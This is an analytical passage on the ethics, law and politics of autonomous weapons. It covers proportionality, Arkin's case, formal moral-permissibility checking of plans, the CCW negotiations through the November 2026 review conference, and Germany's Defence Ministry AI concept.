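Even if a commander accepts full responsibility for an attack, it may be illegal. Two rules of Additional Protocol I matter most. The rule of distinction in Article 48 requires armies always to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

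The rule of proportionality therefore permits some civilian deaths. It also concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack can be lawful even if it kills more people than anyone foresaw, and an attack that kills nobody by luck can still be unlawful.

Distinction is partly a problem of recognition, which better sensors and training data could reduce. Proportionality, however, requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage. A program can estimate how many people are in a building, but no formula converts lives into military advantage. That advantage also depends on facts far from the target. Destroying a bridge may be valuable before enemy tanks cross it and almost worthless afterward, and a drone without a radio link cannot receive updates about such changes. Critics therefore hold that a person must do the weighing.

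Human commanders have no formula either, so lacking one does not by itself disqualify a machine. A commander could also do the weighing in advance and allow a drone to attack tanks within a small area of open desert for the next 20 minutes. The software would then have nothing to weigh. But the commander's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies and the more civilians live in the area. The objection is therefore much stronger against a drone that searches a city for hours than against a missile that searches an empty stretch of sea for warships.

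### Whether machines could obey the law better than soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in 2009 and 2010. As Simpson and Müller summarise it, armies may use robots to fight if this leads to fewer deaths than using human soldiers. Arkin thought that robots could reduce deaths because they feel neither fear nor anger. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching stranger is armed may shoot to save their own life. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until it has identified the target.

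Simpson and Müller did not think that fewer deaths were enough, because the reduction might come from shifting danger onto a few people. In their example, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them will probably die. One policy reduces the expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, and those people could reasonably object. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths and makes everybody safer, though not equally.

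In their view, autonomous weapons can resemble the second policy. The attacking army's soldiers escape the danger, and the enemy's civilians are better off if the robots endanger them less than soldiers would. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The weapons must pose a lower risk to civilians than an all-human army does, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. They wanted public authorities to enforce these standards, much as they license drugs, rather than ban the weapons. Whether robots can meet the first condition is disputed. Simpson and Müller cited Arkin as an optimist and the British roboticist Noel Sharkey as a sceptic.

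Sparrow later argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific circumstances, though he remained a critic of the weapons.

In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), the American defence institute DKI APCSS extended Arkin's comparison from obedience to accountability. Decisions under stress have always been opaque, since soldiers act on imperfect information and later rely on imperfect memory. An AI system can record what information it used and which options it rejected, which would give a court better evidence against a commander.

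This is a good argument for keeping records, but it applies better to a computer at headquarters than to a small attack drone. A drone that explodes on its target may destroy its own record, and one without a radio link cannot send a copy. The army that launched it would also control any copy. And, as Matthias pointed out, people can only use a neural network's behaviour to infer what it has learned, so a record of its inputs and outputs may show what it did but not why.

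Russia's use of the V2U drone, which apparently cannot tell soldiers from civilians, is a more direct reason for doubt. It weakens the case for basing policy on Arkin's argument, because armies have not waited for robots that obey the law better than people. It does not refute Arkin, who argued about what robots could become. A rule that allowed only lawful robots would depend on the same governments to test them honestly. A ban would depend on those governments too, but outsiders could detect some breaches from wreckage, which cannot show how carefully anyone tested a drone.

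### Nebel's work on the morality of plans

Nebel has worked on the closely related technical question of how a program can check a plan against moral principles. Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Nebel published *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. In the University of Freiburg's list of his publications, its abstract is nearly identical to that of their 2019 conference paper, *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*.

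Lindner and colleagues do not discuss weapons in the conference paper or in the abstract of the journal article. They had vehicles and household robots in mind, and took their examples from moral philosophy. Nebel does not argue for or against a ban in this work, but it is useful here because it shows exactly what information a program would need before it could judge an attack.

In the conference paper, a planning task has four parts:

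- variables that describe the situation, such as whether a person is alive or dead
- actions, each with conditions for using it and effects on the variables
- the initial state
- the goal

Some actions belong to the agent, while others, such as the movement of a runaway tram, happen by themselves at fixed times. A plan contains only the agent's actions. Lindner and colleagues add a function *u* that gives every fact and each of the agent's actions a moral value, which is a negative number if it is bad, zero if it is neutral and a positive number if it is good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of all facts true in it.

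These numbers let them define several moral principles precisely. Under deontology, which judges actions in themselves, a plan is permissible if none of its actions has a negative value. Under utilitarianism, a plan is permissible if no other reachable state has a higher value than its final state. The do-no-harm principle forbids a plan if leaving out some of its actions would have avoided a harm. A stricter principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, also forbids doing nothing when another plan could have prevented the harm.

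The doctrine of double effect is the closest of these principles to the law of war, because it forbids intended harm but tolerates some harm as a side effect. Lindner and colleagues require that every action is good or neutral, that the goal includes something good and nothing bad, that no harm is a means to the goal, and that the final state has a positive total value. The program tests whether a harm is a means by deleting it from the effects of one or more actions. If the plan then no longer reaches the goal, the harm was a means.

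They tested this on the trolley problem. A bystander can divert a tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The doctrine permits diverting the tram, because the five would survive even if the tram spared the one. It forbids pushing a man off a bridge to stop the tram, because the plan works only if he lands on the track.

Checking a plan against an ethical principle can take a long time. Deontology is quick to check, because the program only looks up the value of each action. For do-no-harm and double effect, checking is co-NP-complete. Finding one combination of actions to leave out can be enough to reject a plan, but no known method quickly confirms, in every case, that no such combination exists. A plan with 20 actions has about a million combinations, and one with 40 has about a trillion. For utilitarianism and the Asimov principle, checking is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning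 itself, because the program has to consider what other plans could achieve. These are worst-case results, and a computer could check a short plan for an attack almost instantly.

### A strike plan as an illustration

In an example that does not come from the paper, an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher next to a house where two civilians live. The plan has two actions, flying to the launcher and striking it. The strike destroys the launcher and kills both civilians. Somebody has given the destroyed launcher a value of +10 and each death a value of −2. Both actions and all other facts have a value of 0.

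| Condition of double effect | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every action is good or neutral | Flying 0, striking 0 | Met |
| The goal includes something good | Launcher destroyed, +10 | Met |
| The goal includes nothing bad | The deaths are not part of the goal | Met |
| No harm is a means to the goal | Without the deaths, the launcher is still destroyed | Met |
| The final state has a positive total | 10 − 4 = 6 | Met |

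The program permits the strike. If somebody enters −6 for each death instead, the total is 10 − 12 = −2 and the program forbids the strike, although the launcher, the bomb and the two people are the same. If somebody gives the act of striking a negative value because killing is wrong in itself, the plan fails the first condition whatever the launcher is worth.

The total also depends on which facts the model includes. If an undamaged hospital nearby is added with a value of +5, the total rises from −2 to 3 and the program permits the strike again, although the strike has no effect on the hospital. The sum covers every fact in the final state, including those the plan did not change. Anyone using the method would have to leave those facts out or compare the result with what would have happened without the strike.

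A plan with a positive total is not necessarily proportionate, since lawyers could consider the deaths excessive even if the total were slightly above zero. The law also concerns expected harm, but each plan in the paper has one certain outcome, so the program could not account for the chance that the civilians were out.

The legal dispute is therefore about the program's inputs. Someone has to decide whether the people in the house are civilians, what the launcher is worth and how much their deaths count. Lindner and colleagues left it to the person who builds the model to keep such values consistent. Nebel, Lindner and Bentzen had already discussed how their HERA software could cope with uncertainty about values, according to the abstract in Lindner's list.

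Later work makes the inputs easier to examine. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), Lindner and researchers at King's College London showed how a program can explain its verdict by naming the judgment that decided it, for example that lying is bad. An investigator of a strike could use such an explanation to learn which value made the plan permissible, and then ask who entered it.

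*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that accounts for probabilities and compares plans under several moral theories at once. In one test, the theories ranged from egoism to an absolute ban on stealing, and the planner generally took longer as the number of moral considerations grew. It could show that the theories conflicted, but people still had to choose which theories to include. An army that used such a planner would have to make the same choice before a launch, and the people who chose the theories would share responsibility for the attack.

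## How German policy and the UN talks developed

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Since 2013, German governments have promised to seek an *Ächtung* (outlawing) of some of these weapons. In 2026, the UN talks produced a non-binding text and a plan to draft an instrument by 2028. The same year, the German Defence Ministry published a concept that does not require human interaction for every attack.

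### How the CCW works

The CCW has a general part and several protocols, each on one kind of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The treaty has 128 parties, and 111 states had joined its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese article based on the conference documents. A ban on autonomous weapons would be another such protocol.

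The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block any proposal, including one to negotiate a protocol, even if 127 others support it. One state can also hold up a meeting over procedure alone, because the parties need consensus on their agenda and rules of procedure too. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers. The states met informally instead. In 2025 they skipped the general debate and finished their annual meeting in 31 minutes, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

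The argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. India and South Korea wanted the talks to stay in the CCW for this reason, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions went outside the CCW and agreed on separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons may therefore have to choose between getting a strong treaty and keeping the main producers involved.

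### From informal meetings to a draft text

In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017 and is open to all parties.

The Group's task has changed slowly. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In December 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Its November 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a binding treaty or a political declaration, so states that disagreed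 about a treaty could still work on the same text.

The Group held 30 days of formal meetings on this over three years. In the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), a group of states already called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on that basis, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

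### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. It has dealt with autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The 2023 resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York in 2025. The October 2026 draft called on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. The votes below were cast in the First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament before the full Assembly votes.

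| Year | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Germany voted for the resolution in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it was not among the five countries that voted against, which 日本時事新聞 reported were the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus. China abstained. The total has hardly changed in four years, but the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, has changed sides. Its change of position matters more in Geneva than in New York, because an American objection is enough to stop a treaty in the CCW.

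### What German governments promised

In their 2013 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) promised to work for an *Ächtung* (proscription), under international law, of fully automated weapons that take the decision to attack away from people. In their 2018 agreement, they rejected autonomous weapons that are removed from human control and promised to outlaw them worldwide. The new wording left unclear whether this required a treaty, and whether "removed from human control" covered any weapon that picks its own targets or only a machine that nobody directs at all.

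German diplomats were asking for less than the word *Ächtung* suggests. In November 2017 Germany and France proposed a non-binding political declaration to the Group of Governmental Experts. This fell short of the 2013 promise, which had referred to international law. The 2018 promise did not mention international law, so the government could call for an *Ächtung* in Berlin and seek a declaration in Geneva without contradicting itself. The majority in the Bundestag could likewise support an *Ächtung* while rejecting opposition motions for a ban, and it did both.

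The Bundestag held a hearing on lethal autonomous weapons in 2019 and received its technology assessment in 2020. That year, the government told the opposition party Die Linke that the decision to use lethal force, and the responsibility for it, must remain with people. In *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the newsroom CORRECTIV, Eckert (2026) cited this answer as evidence of how closely the government then tied control to a human decision.

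The SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP renewed the promise in their coalition agreement of November 2021, but changed it slightly to reject lethal autonomous weapons that are *completely* removed from human control. That wording would no longer cover a weapon over which somebody keeps a little control.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany gave priority to rearmament. The government set up a €100 billion special fund for the Bundeswehr, and in April 2022 the Bundestag's budget committee approved weapons for the Bundeswehr's Heron drones. Germany did not give up the idea of a ban, and by 2024 it had gone further than before by supporting a legally binding CCW protocol, according to *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (Fersen 2026), a critical essay on German policy.

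The protocol would cover only a narrow class of weapons, however. In April 2026 the government told the Bundestag that it wanted to prohibit only fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It would permit weapons with automated functions and weapons with autonomous functions under human control. It also regards AI-supported loitering munitions, single-use drones that circle over an area before attacking, as necessary for credible deterrence. By 2026 the government supported a treaty, whereas in 2018 its diplomats had proposed a declaration that was weaker than what Germany had promised.

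### The Geneva text of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts agreed on its elements by consensus in a report dated 4 September 2026, after negotiating into the night. The text, which is not binding, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can kill, and that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. A weapon doesn't count if the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and the time.

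This excludes a drone that flies the last stretch on its own to a tank its operator has picked. It would probably include the Russian drone that found propane tanks by itself in Zaporizhzhia, because nobody seems to have chosen those tanks.

States are to keep such weapons under responsible human command, and responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. They should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily.

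Much of what the draft prohibits already follows from the law of war, as Human Rights Watch objected in January in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The organisation wanted the draft to also ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that inherently lack meaningful human control.

The final text was weaker still. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that in the last hours states had considerably diluted three years of work, including the definition and the protections for civilians. According to Fersen, the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until late at night, and the United States mainly wanted leeway on how people exercise their judgment. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that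 important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama's delegate said the gaps include ethical considerations and practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects had broad support but was left out of the text.

The Group's working rule allowed such late changes. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) opens with the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. A state could therefore accept a paragraph for two years and reopen it on the last day, leaving the other states to choose between a weaker paragraph and no report.

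The US delegate, by contrast, praised the agreed description of the weapons, which had "long eluded" the Group, and the paragraphs on control and human judgment. France, which was open to negotiations, also thought experts still had work to do, for instance on legal reviews of modified weapons and on how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission. The description is a gain, since states can hardly regulate weapons they cannot define, but a state could endorse the whole text without giving up any weapon it has.

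### The review conference of November 2026

The next decision was for the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining questions in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions.

The United States proposed a non-binding instrument. In its working paper of 4 November it gave several reasons:

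- States could adapt a non-binding text more easily to changes in technology and military practice.
- They could apply it at once, without waiting for ratification.
- Autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly.
- Nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions.

The first two are practical advantages, but they would matter most to a government that intends to comply, and a non-binding text does little to restrain one that doesn't. The claim about civilians is the diplomats' version of Ronald Arkin's argument and has the same weakness, which is that it depends on how armies use the weapons. The ICRC rejected the last claim. It wanted a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

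| | Aim | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference endorsed the September elements and told the Group to turn them into an instrument. The Group must also recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so every state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

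Reports differ on who was to blame, and the conference's final document names nobody. Walsroder Zeitung's *Autonome Waffen* (2026) named the United States in its headline. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) follows the Guardian's report that an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) mentions both countries.

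Both countries had made their opposition clear beforehand. Russia's delegate had said in September that he saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. At the start of the conference, Russia also blocked all formal sessions by refusing to accept the agenda, in a dispute over the right of the EU and others to speak. Either country could have prevented a treaty mandate alone, so a change in the American position would not have been enough to secure one.

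The German government favoured a binding treaty, according to Walsroder Zeitung. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour by the middle of the week.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Thomas Küchenmeister, who speaks for Stop Killer Robots in Germany, complained that the mandate contained no ambition to ban the weapons soon and that the arms race would go on unchecked. The Swiss have a point, because drafting an instrument goes further than listing its elements. But the step is small for a process that began in 2013, and the Russian V2U drones were flying without any radio link about a year before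 the conference met.

A majority of the parties has one other option inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the treaty, it can call a special conference to consider a new protocol. Panama's delegate drew attention to this article, which a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had listed as a possibility. A special conference would start negotiations, but it would probably still need consensus to adopt a protocol.

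### The Defence Ministry's AI concept

While these talks went on, Germany changed its own rules. A Defence Ministry concept on artificial intelligence came into force on 9 April 2026. The ministry kept it classified until August, when it published a version. In the concept's best-known sentence, the ministry writes that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". The degree of human involvement depends on the situation and can be lower in air combat or at sea than in a city.

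In the passages that Fersen quotes, Germany and France consider human control sufficient if people understand how the weapon works, validate the rules for its use, review its legality, and set a precise framework for the mission's goal, types of target, duration and area. The September text from Geneva contains similar limits. According to Eckert, Germany also argued in Geneva that permanent direct human control is not necessary.

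The ministry told CORRECTIV that the decision to use military force remains with people, and gave two examples of what a weapon could then do by itself. Once a person had released them, a ship's defences could fight incoming missiles, drones or attack boats. A weapon could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers.

Under the usual definition, the Russian V2U and the drone in Zaporizhzhia are both autonomous weapon systems if they select their targets after activation, but the ministry does not count them among the weapons it wants to outlaw. In a footnote to the concept, it defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that is designed primarily to use lethal force against people alone and that perceives, assesses, decides, acts, evaluates and learns without any human influence or control. A weapon must meet all these conditions, and neither of the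 two would. The V2U, for example, also attacks vehicles and infrastructure. Fersen asks which existing or planned device would meet the definition, and it is hard to name one.

The ministry has serious reasons for loosening the link between control and interaction. A crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, and could lose the ship if a sailor has to approve each shot. The concept also points out that people are sometimes slower and more prone to error than AI systems. Frank Sauer and Vanessa Vohs, of the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, welcomed the end of the old formula "human in the loop" and considered the concept up to date. A person in the loop may have too little time for meaningful control, which is one argument for dropping the formula. Küchenmeister also observed this, but concluded that armies should have stricter rules.

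Suppressive fire is a harder case than missile defence because it is aimed at places where people are, and they may include civilians or soldiers trying to surrender. Fersen objects that whoever sets a framework decides only on categories, and no longer on the individual the weapon finds. An officer who orders artillery fire doesn't choose individuals either, but does choose the place. A weapon that has several hours to search a large area also selects the place. The objection is therefore strong only against a wide framework.

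This makes the breadth of the framework important. Christoph Marischka, of the antimilitarist research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung, complained that the concept contains no clear restrictions. The ministry did not tell CORRECTIV which steps of an attack, from finding a target to firing at it, a person must decide, saying that this depends on the individual case. This flexibility helps commanders but makes it hard for parliament or a court to tell when the Bundeswehr has broken its own rule. The Bundeswehr (2026) assures the public that people should continue to make the important decisions but does not specify which ones.

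Calls for firmer rules have come from both the arms industry and legal scholarship. In June, Tageblatt's *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (2026) reported that Armin Papperger, the head of Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, favours a ban on letting AI decide on the use of weapons and sees it as a matter for the international community. This position fits Rheinmetall's commercial interests, since a ban as narrow as the government's would let the company go on selling weapons with autonomous functions, and an international ban would also bind its competitors. In November, the legal scholar Marxsen argued in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026) that states still need to specify what meaningful human control requires, and that Germany should press hard for international rules.

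In December Ralf Stegner, an SPD member of the Bundestag, referred to the AI concept when he called for clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's use of autonomous weapons (*Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, 2026). The concept is therefore controversial even within the SPD, which is part of the governing coalition and is the party of Defence Minister Boris Pistorius.

### The influence of scientists' appeals

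No source shows that an appeal by scientists changed a decision by the German government or the parties to the CCW. The parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts a year and a half after the 2015 open letter. The letter may have contributed to that decision, but the talks were already under way when it appeared. The 2021 coalition adopted an aim that the Gesellschaft für Informatik had supported since 2019, but the CDU/CSU and the SPD had already promised an *Ächtung* in 2013 and 2018.

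The November 2021 appeal is the clearest test of whether the opposition influenced German policy, because it made a specific demand, that Germany not arm the Bundeswehr's drones. Within the month, the parties negotiating the coalition agreed to allow armed drones.
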